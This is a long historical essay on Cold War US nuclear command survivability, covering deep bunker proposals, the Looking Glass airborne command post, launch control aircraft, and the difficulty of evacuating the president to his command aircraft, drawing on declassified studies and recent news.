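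The design put the centre 3,500 feet underground, where it was supposed to survive several explosions of 100 to 200 megatons at the surface, or weapons of up to 100 megatons that first penetrated 70 to 100 feet into the ground. The largest bomb the Soviet Union had tested, in 1961, yielded 50 megatons. Engineers estimated that the structure would need to withstand 5,000 to 10,000 psi, but these figures came from theoretical calculations, and some officials regarded them as speculation.

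The table compares the plans for the two deep bunkers. A dash means that the accounts give no figure.

| Plan | Depth (feet) | Floor area (square feet) | People | Time sealed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC centre, October 1961 | 3,500 | 20,000 | – | – | $54 or $64 million |
| SAC centre, March 1962 | 3,500 | 40,000 | 213 | 30 days | – |
| SAC centre, November 1962 | probably 4,100 | – | – | 9 weeks | probably $115 million |
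| Washington centre, smaller version | 3,500 | 10,000 | 50 | 30 days | $110 million |
| Washington centre, larger version | 3,500 | 100,000 | 300 | 30 days | $310 million |

Wainstein and colleagues give $310 million as the cost of the smaller Washington version. This is almost certainly a mistake, because McNamara's draft of November 1963 and a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs two months later both give it as the cost of the 300-person version.

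McNamara lacked confidence in the wider command and control system that the bunker would join. At a budget meeting five days after Kennedy's assassination, he said that he did not understand how the system was supposed to work, and he held its budget to $158 million instead of $208 million (Keeny, 1963, *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963*). In December he nevertheless approved planning for the 50-person bunker, with provision to enlarge it later. Raven Rock would close regardless of which version he built.

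### The Joint Chiefs' objections

On 10 January 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised McNamara that they could not justify the bunker as a military command centre. They expected it to take more than 36 percent of the roughly $860 million proposed for the national command system over five years. The $310 million would pay for little besides construction, and communications equipment would cost extra. They feared that the project would take money from the mobile command posts, which they considered more desirable, and delay a new centre at the Pentagon.

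They also thought it was too small, because the version for 50 people would only be a place to survive and even 300 people would not be enough to run a nuclear war. Later that year the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that their own part of the work would require about 50 military staff, plus another 175 people to maintain, guard and supply the bunker and operate its communications. That would have left about 75 places in the larger version for the president's civilian advisers and anyone from other departments.

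The Joint Chiefs also doubted whether messages or people could get out of the bunker. They accepted that it might be useful as an emergency shelter for the president and a few advisers if someone could solve both problems. Leaders could go down quickly in a crisis, with less disruption and public alarm than if they left the capital. The president would have to decide whether such a shelter was worth the money.

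By February 1965 they sounded more favourable, calling the bunker "a potentially effective means" of keeping a president alive when he could not reach any of the existing posts. The change was smaller than it seems, because they had conceded the value of a shelter a year earlier and were now giving it more weight. They still wanted to keep Raven Rock and did not claim that anyone had solved the communications problem.

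The project was dropped at the White House, but the surviving accounts do not establish why. Wainstein and colleagues suggest that the reasons were its cost and the Joint Chiefs' doubts about communications. The War Zone adds that the House Armed Services Committee refused to fund the whole request and that the Vietnam War had become more pressing. It also quotes Spurgeon Keeny, who said in a recollection published in 2006 that President Johnson swore at length when he learned what the budget item was and called it the stupidest idea he had ever heard. According to Keeny, Johnson said he had no intention of hiding in an expensive hole while Washington burned. Keeny also remembered a bunker designed to survive a 20-megaton bomb and house people for several months. Neither detail matches the 1963 plans, so some of his other details may be unreliable too.

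### Alive underground and out of contact

Communications would have been a problem at any depth. Ordinary radio signals cannot pass through thousands of feet of rock, so the occupants would have needed cables running up to antennas at or near the surface, where the rock would not protect the equipment. By the same blast formula, one 100-megaton explosion would destroy antennas built to withstand 70 psi out to about 3 nautical miles. An attacker could therefore try to stop an order from getting out by aiming at the antennas instead of the command centre.

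The Joint Chiefs called the antenna the weakest link in a hardened communications system and thought the best hope was to have many of them. If, for illustration, each antenna had a 10 percent chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others, 10 antennas would give a 65 percent chance that at least one still worked, and 20 would give 88 percent. But if they all stood within reach of the same explosion, the chance might be little better than for one. For antennas built to withstand 70 psi, two would have to be more than 6 miles apart to be sure that no single 100-megaton explosion could destroy both. A deep bunker therefore needs widely spaced antennas on the surface as well as a hardened structure underground. SAC's final plan included hardened and dispersed antennas, which were supposed to be as hard to destroy as the centre itself.

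Another possibility was to send signals through the earth, but by 1964 research had not shown that this would work in practice. Extremely low-frequency radio, which can use largely buried antennas, carries information too slowly for complex messages. It might have carried the order to execute a prepared plan, but it could not have supported the "controlled response" that McNamara wanted.

The Joint Chiefs expected leaders to stay in the bunker after an attack only until they could move somewhere better equipped to run a government. But the chiefs considered both escape and communications "problematical" after a direct attack on Washington with large weapons. If explosions had blocked the shafts, the occupants would have had about a month of supplies while they looked for another way out.

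In 1971 the Pentagon's research and engineering office similarly concluded that a deep command centre would be only as useful as its communications were survivable. Wainstein and colleagues comment that communications as survivable as the centre itself were "simply not realistically available". A command aircraft also depends on radio, but it carries its own transmitters, so an enemy would have to find the aircraft to find them.

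The idea of a deeply buried command centre came back in 1977, when Army engineers began designing one with more than three miles of air tunnels. In 1978 the Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons, reported that such a centre was "an attractive option". It tested tunnels and armoured communications cables in the laboratory and prepared for an underground nuclear explosion that would test them further. The Army project ended in 1979.

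### Raven Rock and the White House today

Raven Rock outlasted all of these projects. The War Zone reported in 2020 that the bunker was still active and that the military had made notable upgrades to it over the years.

The Washington Post's *Secret White House bunker undercuts Trump’s ballroom lawsuit, ex-officials say* (2026) describes a newer, nuclear-proof bunker at the White House that the government built in secret after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to a summary of that report in Ranked News' *White House secret bunker undermines Trump’s security case for $600m ballroom* (2026), the bunker is 60 feet below street level and has its own air supply and enough food for a month. Engineers in 1963 thought a bunker would have to be more than fifty times as deep to survive a direct hit by the largest weapons.

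President Trump's administration is building another underground complex at the White House, beneath the site of a planned ballroom. Lee (2026) reports in *What We Know About the ‘Massive’ Military Complex Being Built* that a court battle over the ballroom has drawn attention to the complex. According to Sellers (2026) in *The White House Already Has a Secret Nuclear Bunker*, officials have told the Supreme Court that it would let the president and senior security officials work from a protected place during an attack. Hitch made much the same case to McNamara in 1962, when he argued for a bunker that leaders could reach without leaving Washington.

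## Looking Glass, the command aircraft that never landed

By the spring of 1963, when General Power's objections ended SAC's deep bunker project, SAC had kept a command post in the air over Nebraska continuously for more than two years. It used converted KC-135 tankers, later renamed EC-135s. *The Airborne Command Post System* (Boensch, 2024) explains that the call sign was Looking Glass because the airborne post mirrored the work of SAC's underground headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base. SAC launched a fresh aircraft three times a day until July 1990.

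### From ground alert to continuous flight

SAC had asked for an airborne command post in September 1958. According to Wainstein and colleagues, it wanted a way to send orders that did not depend on the vulnerable landlines to its bomber bases. Its long-range radio was not a safe substitute because jamming and nuclear explosions could disrupt it.

On 1 July 1960 SAC put five converted tankers on 15-minute ground alert at Offutt, and its generals took turns leading the team on call. Over the next seven months it ordered 42 take-offs without notice, which took an average of 11.4 minutes from order to take-off. The figure in the digital copy of Berger's history is garbled but consistent with this average.

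The trial showed that the idea worked, but with little time to spare. Planners counted on 15 minutes' warning of an intercontinental attack, so an average crew would have had less than four minutes to get clear of the base. If a missile had come from a submarine off the coast, the aircraft would probably still have been on the ground when it hit. On 1 February 1961 General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, told Power to begin continuous flights as soon as possible, and they began two days later.

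Berger says each flight lasted about eight and a half hours. Three flights a day add up to 25.5 hours, which leaves about half an hour of overlap at each change of shift. The overlap was useful because an aircraft is easy to find just after takeoff from a known runway, but not half an hour later.

### The general on board

Each flight carried a SAC general and a small battle staff. In the early years the staff numbered six: a communications controller, two duty controllers and three radio operators. Wainstein and colleagues put the staff at nine, so it may have grown.

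*EC-135, Looking Glass*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the jobs on board in the aircraft's last years. The second in command advised the general on the war plans available to the president. One sergeant knew the exact format and wording of the messages that would start a nuclear strike, and others kept count of every strategic weapon in the American arsenal. An intelligence officer briefed the team. A logistics officer had to find returning bombers a runway with fuel, food and medical care.

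The general's authority grew over time. At first he could raise the alert level of SAC's forces or launch the bombers under "positive control", meaning they would turn back unless they received a further order. Before doing either, he had to establish that the head of SAC, his deputy and the commanders of SAC's numbered air forces (its main regional divisions) were unable to act.

In December 1964 SAC made the handover of command to Looking Glass automatic. If the aircraft lost contact with SAC's ground command system and its crew saw a nuclear explosion over headquarters, the general aboard became acting commander of SAC. He could then take emergency action to protect the forces, but under these procedures he still needed a valid order from the Joint Chiefs to send them to their targets. Wainstein and colleagues write that a one-star general had become a critical link in the chain of command,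 and in some circumstances the one most likely to survive.

### The network around the aircraft

Looking Glass was the centre of SAC's Post-Attack Command Control System. The table shows the plan that McNamara approved in November 1961.

| Aircraft | Normal position | Action on alert |
|---|---|---|
| Looking Glass | In the air near Offutt | Stay up, ready to take command |
| Three command aircraft, one for each numbered air force | On the ground, ready to take off in 15 minutes | Take off and circle above their own headquarters |
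| Three spare command aircraft | On standby | Fly to refuge airfields chosen in advance |
| Converted B-47 bombers with relay radios | On ground or airborne alert at several bases | Take up positions around the area between the four command aircraft |

The network needed relay aircraft because it used ultra-high-frequency (UHF) radio, which travels in a nearly straight line and is blocked by the curve of the earth. Two aircraft at 30,000 feet lose contact at about 425 nautical miles apart. Washington is about 880 nautical miles from Offutt, so a message needed at least two relay aircraft to get there.

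By June 1963 the fleet had 17 command aircraft and 36 relay aircraft. In March 1965 SAC replaced the B-47s with converted tankers, which had more space and could fly longer, and settled on 14 command aircraft and 18 relays. According to Boensch, these aircraft had priority for take-off in an emergency, even over nuclear-armed bombers.

The network was still incomplete during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. SAC scattered its medium bombers among civilian and military airfields so that Soviet missiles in Cuba could not destroy them together. This made the bombers harder to command, because SAC then ran into serious delays in setting up mobile radio links between those airfields and Looking Glass.

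SAC built several other routes for the order to attack:

- Green Pine was a chain of 14 UHF radio stations, 13 of them spread from Alaska to Iceland and one in Sardinia, that could pass the order to bombers already on their way.
- The Emergency Rocket Communications System, which began work in 1967, consisted of six Minuteman missiles with radio transmitters in place of warheads. Each could record a voice message of 30 to 90 seconds and broadcast it repeatedly during its flight.
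- A low-frequency radio network could send short teletype messages. Tests indicated that its signals would lose relatively little strength during and just after nuclear explosions.

The rockets were especially useful to Looking Glass. If an attack destroyed the underground control centres, SAC expected the aircraft's crew to be able to load an order into the rockets and launch them.

### Launching missiles from the air

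By 1967 SAC had more missiles than bombers, and a launch order was useless unless someone survived to carry it out. Each Minuteman squadron had 50 missiles and five underground launch control centres, any two of which could fire all 50 missiles.

A force of 1,000 missiles thus depended on 100 control centres. An attacker could have prevented the launch of all 1,000 missiles, without damaging any of them, by destroying four centres in each of the 20 squadrons, 80 in all. In the mid-1960s engineers found that the centres were more vulnerable to the ground shock of a nuclear explosion than they had expected. Boensch adds that Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate.

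SAC's answer was the Airborne Launch Control System, which let a missile crew aboard an aircraft send the launch command to the silos by UHF radio. The first test launch was at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California on 17 April 1967. In peacetime the airborne crews had no access to armed missiles.

Accounts differ on whether the aircraft could launch missiles without help from the ground. Wainstein and colleagues write that it needed the cooperation of at least one surviving control centre, whereas Boensch writes that the airborne crew could take over once the ground crews were dead or had given them access. On the first account, the aircraft only forced the attacker to destroy all 100 centres instead of 80, while on the second, the missiles could still have been launched after every centre was destroyed.

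Boensch's account is probably right for the finished system. Wainstein and colleagues themselves say its later purpose was to launch missiles that had lost contact with their control centres, so only an early version may have needed a surviving centre.

The aircraft also had to be within line of sight of the missiles and could deal with only one missile squadron at a time. From 1970 a new squadron at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota kept four aircraft on alert, which shared the missile fields with Looking Glass.

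| Aircraft | Where it waited | Missile fields |
|---|---|---|
| Looking Glass | In the air, from Offutt | Whiteman, Missouri |
| Launch control aircraft 1 | Ellsworth, South Dakota | Ellsworth; F.E. Warren, Wyoming |
| Launch control aircraft 2 | Minot, North Dakota | Malmstrom, Montana |
| Launch control aircraft 3 | Minot, North Dakota | Minot and Grand Forks, North Dakota |
| West Auxiliary Command Post | Ellsworth, South Dakota | Spare, and backup to Looking Glass |

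Only Looking Glass was always in the air. From 30,000 feet it could reach ground receivers up to about 210 nautical miles away, a range that included Whiteman but not Ellsworth. If a surprise attack had destroyed the other four aircraft on their runways, Looking Glass would have had to fly to the remaining missile fields one by one. Wainstein and colleagues estimate that this would have taken several hours and might have meant flying through the after-effects of nuclear explosions.

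### What continuous flight bought and what it cost

The main advantage of continuous flight was that one command post did not depend on warning. It was already in the air, whether or not the radars worked or anyone believed them, and whether the missiles came from Siberia or from a submarine near the coast. Even if a Soviet attack destroyed SAC headquarters and every alternate command post on the ground, a general aboard the aircraft could still give orders by radio.

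SAC launched Looking Glass three times a day, or about 32,000 times in 29 years. U.S. Strategic Command's *E-6B Airborne Command Post (ABNCP)*, a fact sheet from 2011, credits the crews with more than 281,000 flying hours without an accident. That exceeds the roughly 258,000 hours between the first flight and the last, as expected if the shifts overlapped. Each flight also required a general, a battle staff and an aircrew.

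The cabin was too small for the staff to do much more than pass on orders. SAC had hoped to make up for this with computers, and the 1961 plan included automatic data-processing equipment for the aircraft. Early in 1962, however, SAC asked to delay the work until it had finished simulations, and in February Power and Assistant Secretary McMillan agreed to do so. McMillan later admitted that the delay had stopped the research.

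Work resumed later that year with little money, because the Air Force's $20 million request for research on airborne automation had been cut to $1 million. In November 1963 Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert halted the purchase of an onboard computer so that engineers could test the equipment on the ground first. They had not managed to make it small enough for the aircraft.

In the mid-1960s SAC told the Joint Chiefs that the staff aboard Looking Glass could survey damage to the United States but not to the enemy. The aircraft had no long-range link for receiving reports from the attacking forces, and it carried too few people and machines to work out what either side had left. Looking Glass could start a nuclear war from prepared plans but could not manage it afterward, and SAC began to press for a larger aircraft.

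Endurance was the other weakness. The Air Force wanted the fleet to keep a command post in the air for at least 30 days, but each aircraft had to land after a shift. The EC-135 could refuel in flight, and its crew included an operator for this, but the tankers also needed fuel and runways. Because an aircraft was always in the air, Looking Glass could operate without its bases for the first hours of a war, but after that it needed a usable airfield, and the Soviet Union had strong reason to attack airfields.

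### The communications finding of 1972

By 1972 Looking Glass had been flying for 11 years. Early that year Eberhardt Rechtin, the Pentagon official who warned against making Raven Rock too comfortable, reported to Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird on a study of the emergency communications network. The study found that the Soviet Union could cut off command to 80 percent of American strategic forces by using less than one percent of its own. Rechtin explained that the American forces would "never get the Go word".

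Rechtin estimated that improvements costing about $4 billion over five to ten years would help somewhat. The attacker would then have to use more of his forces, apparently 10 percent (the declassified copy is unclear here), and would cut off 50 percent of American forces. Rechtin called this "better, but hardly comforting".

In 1970 the United States projected that the Soviet Union would have between about 1,650 and 1,800 intercontinental and submarine missiles by the middle of 1971. If the study's one percent referred to missiles, fewer than 20 would have been enough, hardly more than the Evaluation Group's 1960 figure of 15 for the top command at a CEP of 1 mile. Twelve years of aircraft, rockets and new radio networks had done little to make the American forces harder to paralyse.

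An attacker could achieve this without shooting down Looking Glass. Wainstein and colleagues do not quote a breakdown of the 80 percent, but their account of the network suggests where it was weak. The Green Pine stations depended on leased landlines to SAC headquarters. The relay aircraft waited on a few runways until a warning came. Communications with the missile submarines, by low-frequency radio and a separate set of Navy relay aircraft, were "not entirely satisfactory". Looking Glass itself was also vulnerable, and a Pentagon review that April warned that its small wartime orbit might invite a barrage attack.

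Weak communication links limit the benefit of protecting a command post. Suppose a post has a 90 percent chance of surviving and its link to a group of bombers has a 20 percent chance. An order then has an 18 percent chance of arriving. Making the post indestructible would raise that only to 20 percent, but doubling the link's chance of surviving to 40 percent would raise it to 36 percent. By 1972 SAC had probably gained most of what it could from protecting the post, and the next improvement had to come from the links.

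Progress on the links had been very slow. McNamara ordered a study of an emergency low-frequency network in February 1963, but the Joint Chiefs did not take central charge of the work until May 1969. The project had no chief engineer until a year later. Each service had built its own radio systems, and many of them could not exchange messages with the others.

Rechtin wanted more money for communications, so he had a reason to state the finding starkly. He expected others in the Pentagon to challenge it, but thought a second look was very unlikely to turn the result "from bad to good". Other officials had reached similar conclusions. In April 1971 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had reported that a fully survivable command system could not be achieved. He suggested a dedicated satellite system and better low-frequency radios for the aircraft, and asked whether drones could relay messages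 to the Minuteman control centres.

Laird wrote at the bottom of Rechtin's report that the Joint Chiefs were not as aware of the problem as they should be, and that the Pentagon had to convince them, SAC and then Congress. In March 1972 David Packard, who had just stepped down as Laird's deputy, told the *Washington Star* that the United States might be unable to respond at all to a surprise attack. He considered command and control the weakest part of the country's strategic forces.

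### The end of continuous flight

SAC ended the continuous flights on 24 July 1990. Carl Brown, then on the battle staff, recalls that General John Chain, the head of SAC, was the general on board for the last one. After that, the aircraft waited on ground alert and flew once a day at a random time. If those flights were as long as the old shifts, there was about a one-in-three chance that Looking Glass would be in the air when a surprise attack began.

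A 1998 Navy news item republished by FAS lists the decision among the changes that came with the end of the Cold War. With a surprise attack less likely, 1,095 flights a year were hard to justify. Ground alert had also become safer than in 1961, because satellites gave earlier warning of an intercontinental attack. A missile from a nearby submarine could still arrive too quickly for the aircraft to take off, but because the flights were random, an attacker could not count on finding the aircraft on its runway.

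The rest of the network shrank quickly. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers and half of the missiles off alert, and the launch control aircraft at Ellsworth stood down soon afterwards. SAC closed on 1 June 1992, and the new U.S. Strategic Command took over Looking Glass.

### The Navy's aircraft

The Navy's E-6B Mercury has flown the Looking Glass mission since 1 October 1998. The Navy already used these aircraft, which are based on the Boeing 707 airliner, to relay orders to its missile submarines, a mission called TACAMO ("Take Charge and Move Out"). The Pentagon merged the two missions to save money, according to the news item kept by FAS.

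The E-6B carries a general or admiral and a battle staff much like the old one, and it can still send launch commands to missiles in their silos. Two of its flight crew operate the long wire antenna it trails to communicate with submarines. One aircraft can reach bombers, land-based missiles and submarines directly, which removes some of the links that worried Rechtin. But it cannot be within line of sight of Montana's missile silos and far out over the ocean at the same time, so the merged fleet still needs several aircraft to do both jobs well. In 2011, U.S. Strategic Command described Looking Glass as on alert around the clock, either on the ground or in the air.

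The E-6B was still in service in late 2026. The Pentagon is modernising the Looking Glass aircraft (WP Tech, *29 lat w powietrzu. Looking Glass to polisa bezpieczeństwa USA*, 2026), while the Navy prepares the E-130J Phoenix II to take over the submarine mission. On 15 October 2026 the Navy accepted the first C-130J-30 transport that it will convert into an E-130J (Seapower, *Navy accepts first C-130J-30 for next-generation TACAMO fleet*, 2026). In November it added $1.13 billion to Northrop Grumman's contract for three test aircraft and their first spare parts (Singsit, *Northrop Grumman wins $1.1bn US Navy contract for E-130J test aircraft*, 2026).

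The Navy plans to buy 31 of the new aircraft to replace a fleet about half that size, according to Aviation Week's *New Report Details E-130J Tacamo Fleet Size, Costs*. The propeller-driven C-130J flies at perhaps three-quarters of the E-6B's speed, so by the barrage formula an attacker would need about 1,140 weapons instead of 2,025 to cover the area where it could be half an hour after the last sighting. That is still far more than anyone would use on one aircraft. But the C-130J can use shorter and rougher runways, so its crew would have more places to land once the main bases were gone.

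The Phoenix II is some years from service. EconoTimes' *U.S. Navy Receives C-130J-30 for Planned E-130J TACAMO Mission* (2026) cites a Government Accountability Office timeline that puts the critical design review, where officials approve the detailed design, in late 2027. Newdick's *First C-130J For Navy’s New E-130J Phoenix II Ballistic Submarine Communications Fleet* (2026) describes the new aircraft as taking over the submarine mission from the E-6B. The Pentagon will need another aircraft for Looking Glass and airborne launch control before the E-6B retires, unless the Phoenix II takes on those missions too.

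## The president's command aircraft and the problem of reaching it

SAC had enough generals to put one on every Looking Glass flight, but the president could not spend the Cold War in the air. His aircraft, the National Emergency Airborne Command Post (NEACP), waited on the ground outside Washington. Wainstein and colleagues describe it as potentially the most survivable of the four national command posts once it was airborne and away from likely targets. The difficulty was getting the president aboard and the aircraft clear of those targets within minutes.

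### Three tankers at Andrews

The Air Force proposed the aircraft in the winter of 1960–61, a few months after SAC began testing its own. It was to wait on ground alert at Andrews Air Force Base, take the president and his party aboard, and be circling outside the Washington target area within 15 minutes. The Joint Chiefs approved a trial in March 1961. According to The War Zone, regular service began on 19 February 1962 with three converted KC-135 tankers. One was ready to take off within 15 minutes and was the only one that would have been useful to the president in a surprise attack. The second could take off within an hour, and crews used the third for training when it was not in maintenance.

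Each aircraft could fly for at least 15 hours without refuelling, a figure that later rose to 20. By alternating between the air and the ground, it could support a command group for about 10 days. Operating for that long depended on suitable runways and elaborate support equipment. In *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, a study for Congress, Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard (1981) did not expect these to be available after a nuclear exchange.

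Presidents took little notice of the aircraft at first. The War Zone found no record that Kennedy or Johnson ever inspected it. In May 1969, Nixon became the first president to fly on it, traveling from Florida to Washington in one of the EC-135Js that had replaced the original three. The staff put him through a mock attack. H. R. Haldeman, one of his closest aides, wrote in his journal that the exercise was "pretty scary" and had shown Nixon how few options he would have.

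### The 747 and room to choose

The cabin of the president's command aircraft was so small that the staff, like those on Looking Glass, could do little more than pass on orders. In 1970 the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, a group of prominent citizens reviewing the Pentagon for Nixon, concluded that the aircraft would survive if it was in the air but was too small to be of much use.

SAC had formally proposed a larger aircraft in 1964, with better communications and a battle staff of 30 to 40. It wanted a version of Lockheed's C-5 transport, but the Boeing 747 was chosen. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs argued that the existing aircraft already let a president carry out a single fixed plan. A 747 would have room for the people and equipment needed to work out what an attack had hit and to choose among several responses. He suspected the Pentagon's research and engineering office of wanting only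 the simpler capability, but the office turned out to agree with him. Deputy Secretary Packard wanted a well-equipped aircraft near Washington so that the president would not have to depend on Looking Glass.

In December 1971 the Pentagon chose a plan to have seven 747s, designated E-4, flying in 1975. After cost overruns, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger dropped the seventh aircraft in July 1975 and postponed a decision on two more. A month later he assigned duties to the remaining four. One would be airborne around the clock for the head of SAC, one would wait on the ground for the president, one would back up both, and the last would train crews. The War Zone calls these assignments unrealistic, and the first must have been, because SAC needed three launches a day to keep one EC-135 in the air and no single aircraft can fly for weeks without maintenance.

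President Carter flew on an E-4 on 11 February 1977, three weeks after taking office. The National Security Archive's *Foreign Relations Volume Illuminates National Security Policymaking During Carter Presidency* records that he received a secret briefing on the nuclear war plan during the flight. Three days later he told the Pentagon to cancel the remaining orders, which he considered expensive and unnecessary, and the fleet has stayed at four.

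In 1981 Hamre and colleagues estimated the cost of buying two more aircraft. Their totals imply about $970 million over ten years, including operation. They also identified a problem that more aircraft would not solve. Better information about an attack would give the president more options but no more time to choose among them, and the options would be of little use if he was dead and nobody had found his successor.

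### From warning to take-off

For a president to escape on the aircraft, several things had to happen in order. Satellites or radars had to detect the missiles, and officers had to decide that the warning was real. Someone had to tell the president, and a helicopter had to collect him from the White House and fly him to Andrews. The crew then had to take off and get far enough away to survive an explosion over the base.

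Soviet submarines off the Atlantic coast carried SS-N-6 missiles, which The War Zone estimates would have reached the White House in six to ten minutes. Carter's staff described their 1977 evacuation drills in the *Memorandum From Crisis Management Staff to the President's Assistant* (1977), which the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published. They had inherited emergency procedures that they found "neglected, rusty, and out of date", partly because the same helicopters, cars and communications also served the president's ordinary travel. A drill in March went badly. After months of repairs to the system, a drill evacuation to the aircraft on 9 July took 19 minutes, which the staff considered a good result. The memorandum does not make clear whether the 19 minutes included take-off.

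The table compares the time needed for that drill with the time available. It assumes that the president leaves as soon as the warning arrives and counts the submarine missile's whole flight time as warning, which is generous.

| | Intercontinental missile | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Time available (minutes) | about 27 | 6 to 10 |
| July 1977 drill (minutes) | 19 | 19 |
| Result | 8 minutes to spare | 9 to 13 minutes too late |

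Deciding whether to retaliate could also take up much of the eight minutes. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, a former secretary of defense, who said a president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. If the president decided before leaving, one to five minutes would remain for any further delay, the take-off and the escape. In 1963 McNamara's staff had allowed ten minutes just to get clear of a 50-megaton explosion. A smaller warhead would require less time, but the margin was thin even for the slower missiles.

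The start of a real warning would also have been less orderly than a drill. At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski said he would wait for a second call confirming the launch and the targets. Waiting was sensible, since the warning was false, but if it had been true, the president would have had less time to reach his aircraft.

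In 1968, the Evaluation Group estimated in Report 129 that the Soviet Union could kill the president and all 15 of his listed successors in five to six minutes. An evacuation three times as fast as the 1977 drill would still have taken longer than that. The group expected that getting a decision from the president or a successor would remain the most uncertain step in launching the nuclear forces after an attack.

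In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that arrangements for keeping the national leadership alive were "critically deficient". The finding appears in a secret history of "strategic connectivity", the links between the president and the nuclear forces, which the Joint Chiefs' historians completed in 1982. *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (Burr, 2012) quotes the board's reasoning. With only a few minutes to act, a president caught in Washington could command the forces until the attack killed him or try to escape, "but not both".

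### Six weaknesses in the airborne posts

On 26 April 1972 the Evaluation Group issued Report 179, which examined command aircraft generally, including Looking Glass and the Navy's relay aircraft. It listed six weaknesses:

- The aircraft were on 15-minute ground alert, but every one of their bases was within 13.8 minutes' flight of waters where a submarine could launch an SS-N-6.
- The aircraft gave off distinctive radio signals that enemy aircraft could home in on.
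- Air defences did not cover the south-central United States, so an enemy aircraft might get through there unnoticed.
- Looking Glass had a small emergency orbit, which might look attractive for a barrage attack.
- The procedures of the Navy's relay aircraft in the Atlantic made them very easy to track.
- The radio links between command aircraft over the United States and those overseas were unreliable amid nuclear explosions.

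The first weakness is that the aircraft might not take off in time. At the safest base, a crew that used its full 15 minutes would have been 1.2 minutes late even if the order to go had arrived at the moment of launch. SAC's trial take-offs in 1960 and 1961 were faster, averaging 11.4 minutes, but officers would also have needed time to detect the missile and pass on the warning. If that took three minutes, an average crew at the safest base would have been leaving the runway as the warhead arrived, and crews closer to the coast would have had less time. These estimates allow no time for a president to board.

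The other five apply mainly to aircraft already in the air. Two of them would help an attacker keep track of the aircraft. An enemy who can follow an aircraft's radio signals learns its position again every time it transmits, and a command post has to transmit to do its job. The gap in air defences made this more dangerous, although an enemy bomber would have taken hours to arrive.

An attacker who knows the aircraft's orbit has to cover only that area, however old his last sighting is. By the barrage formula, he needs 2,025 weapons to cover everywhere an aircraft could have flown in the half hour since it was last seen. If he knows that it stays within 50 nautical miles of a certain point, he needs 100, and if it stays within 25 miles, he needs 25. Both distances are illustrations, because the group's summary does not give the size of the orbit. The Pentagon could have fixed this problem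 cheaply by making the orbit larger and less regular. The new 747s were expected to remove some of the six weaknesses, but by no means all.

### Ground alert and airborne alert

On this evidence, an aircraft in the air was much harder to destroy in the first minutes of a war than one on the ground. An attacker would have needed only one or two missiles to hit a known runway near the coast, but dozens of weapons to destroy an aircraft in flight, or many more if its crew varied their route.

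A later study by the Joint Chiefs gave a similar result. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979), officers told Carter's senior advisers in April 1979 that a Soviet attack would destroy the White House, the presidential helicopter and the national military command centres soon after it began. SAC's airborne command post and its supporting network would survive. Part of that network waited on the ground at inland bases, so distance from the sea and continuous flight had evidently both helped.

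A command aircraft that survived in the air might still be unable to get orders through. Another briefing at the same meeting found it "very uncertain" that command aircraft could get an order to the missile submarines, although some fairly cheap improvements would help a good deal. A separate SAC study, which Burr summarises, found that the president's aircraft was vulnerable to the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion and could not be relied on to pass an order to the forces.

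By 1981 every nuclear commander except the head of NORAD, the air defence command, had a command aircraft, but Hamre and colleagues explain that the expense stopped all of them except SAC from keeping one in the air continuously. The president's fleet of three EC-135s, and later four E-4s, was also too small to do so.

Even with more money, continuous flight would not have solved the president's problem, because he could not board an aircraft circling at 30,000 feet. It would have kept a military staff alive and in contact, but they would still have needed an order from someone authorized to give it. Airborne alert could have protected the whole command only if every flight carried an official with that authority.

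### Moving the aircraft away from Washington

Participants in the April 1979 meeting discussed several remedies, including moving the president's aircraft inland from Andrews and stationing a better helicopter closer to the White House. General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, worried that others would not see how important these changes were. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance questioned whether the helicopter would be destroyed.

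In October 1981 the aircraft was still at Andrews. Its later alert bases included Offutt, in Nebraska, and Grissom, in Indiana, where ground facilities let it stand ready without running its engines. Grissom is about 440 nautical miles from Washington, or an hour's flight. The move gave the aircraft a better chance of getting off the ground, but a president in Washington could no longer expect to reach it by helicopter within the warning time. The aircraft would have to survive the attack and then meet him or his successor at a usable runway.

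The War Zone reports that Carter planned to stay in Washington while Vice President Walter Mondale boarded the command aircraft at DEFCON 2, the second-highest state of military alert. Mondale would then take over if Carter was killed. The War Zone calls the plan "a meaningless gesture" because submarine missiles could arrive so quickly. That criticism is fair for an attack without warning but too harsh for a crisis, when Mondale could already have been in the air before the missiles were launched.

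The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared in the National Security Council*, written in 1980, reports that American intelligence agencies expected extreme tension to precede any war in Europe. Most of them thought the Soviet Union and its allies would spend at least eight days preparing. The paper also describes an attack aimed only at American leaders as unlikely, but says that any major strike on the nuclear forces would probably target the leaders too.

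A vice president would have had time to board during days of tension, but only if someone told him to go. Presidents tended to stay in Washington because they were needed there, and a White House aide said in a government study in 1962 that this need grew as an emergency came closer. Leaving could also hurt a president politically. In 1972 Senator William Fulbright asked how the British would have felt if Churchill had taken off in a plane while urging them to resist.

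The 1980 paper rated one option high in survivability but poor in endurance. Censors removed the option's name, but it appears to be the airborne one. The paper judged that a president on board probably could not command conventional forces or carry out his duties as head of state and head of government, and it advised against relying on this option alone.

Other measures could improve the president's chances of reaching the aircraft without changing the journey. In 1969 Packard listed defending Washington with anti-missile missiles as one possibility, but interest faded after the 1972 arms agreement. Between 1978 and 1980 the share of missile launches that early-warning satellites detected rose from about 60 percent to 96 percent. An attack became less likely to go unnoticed, but a submarine-launched missile still took only minutes to arrive.

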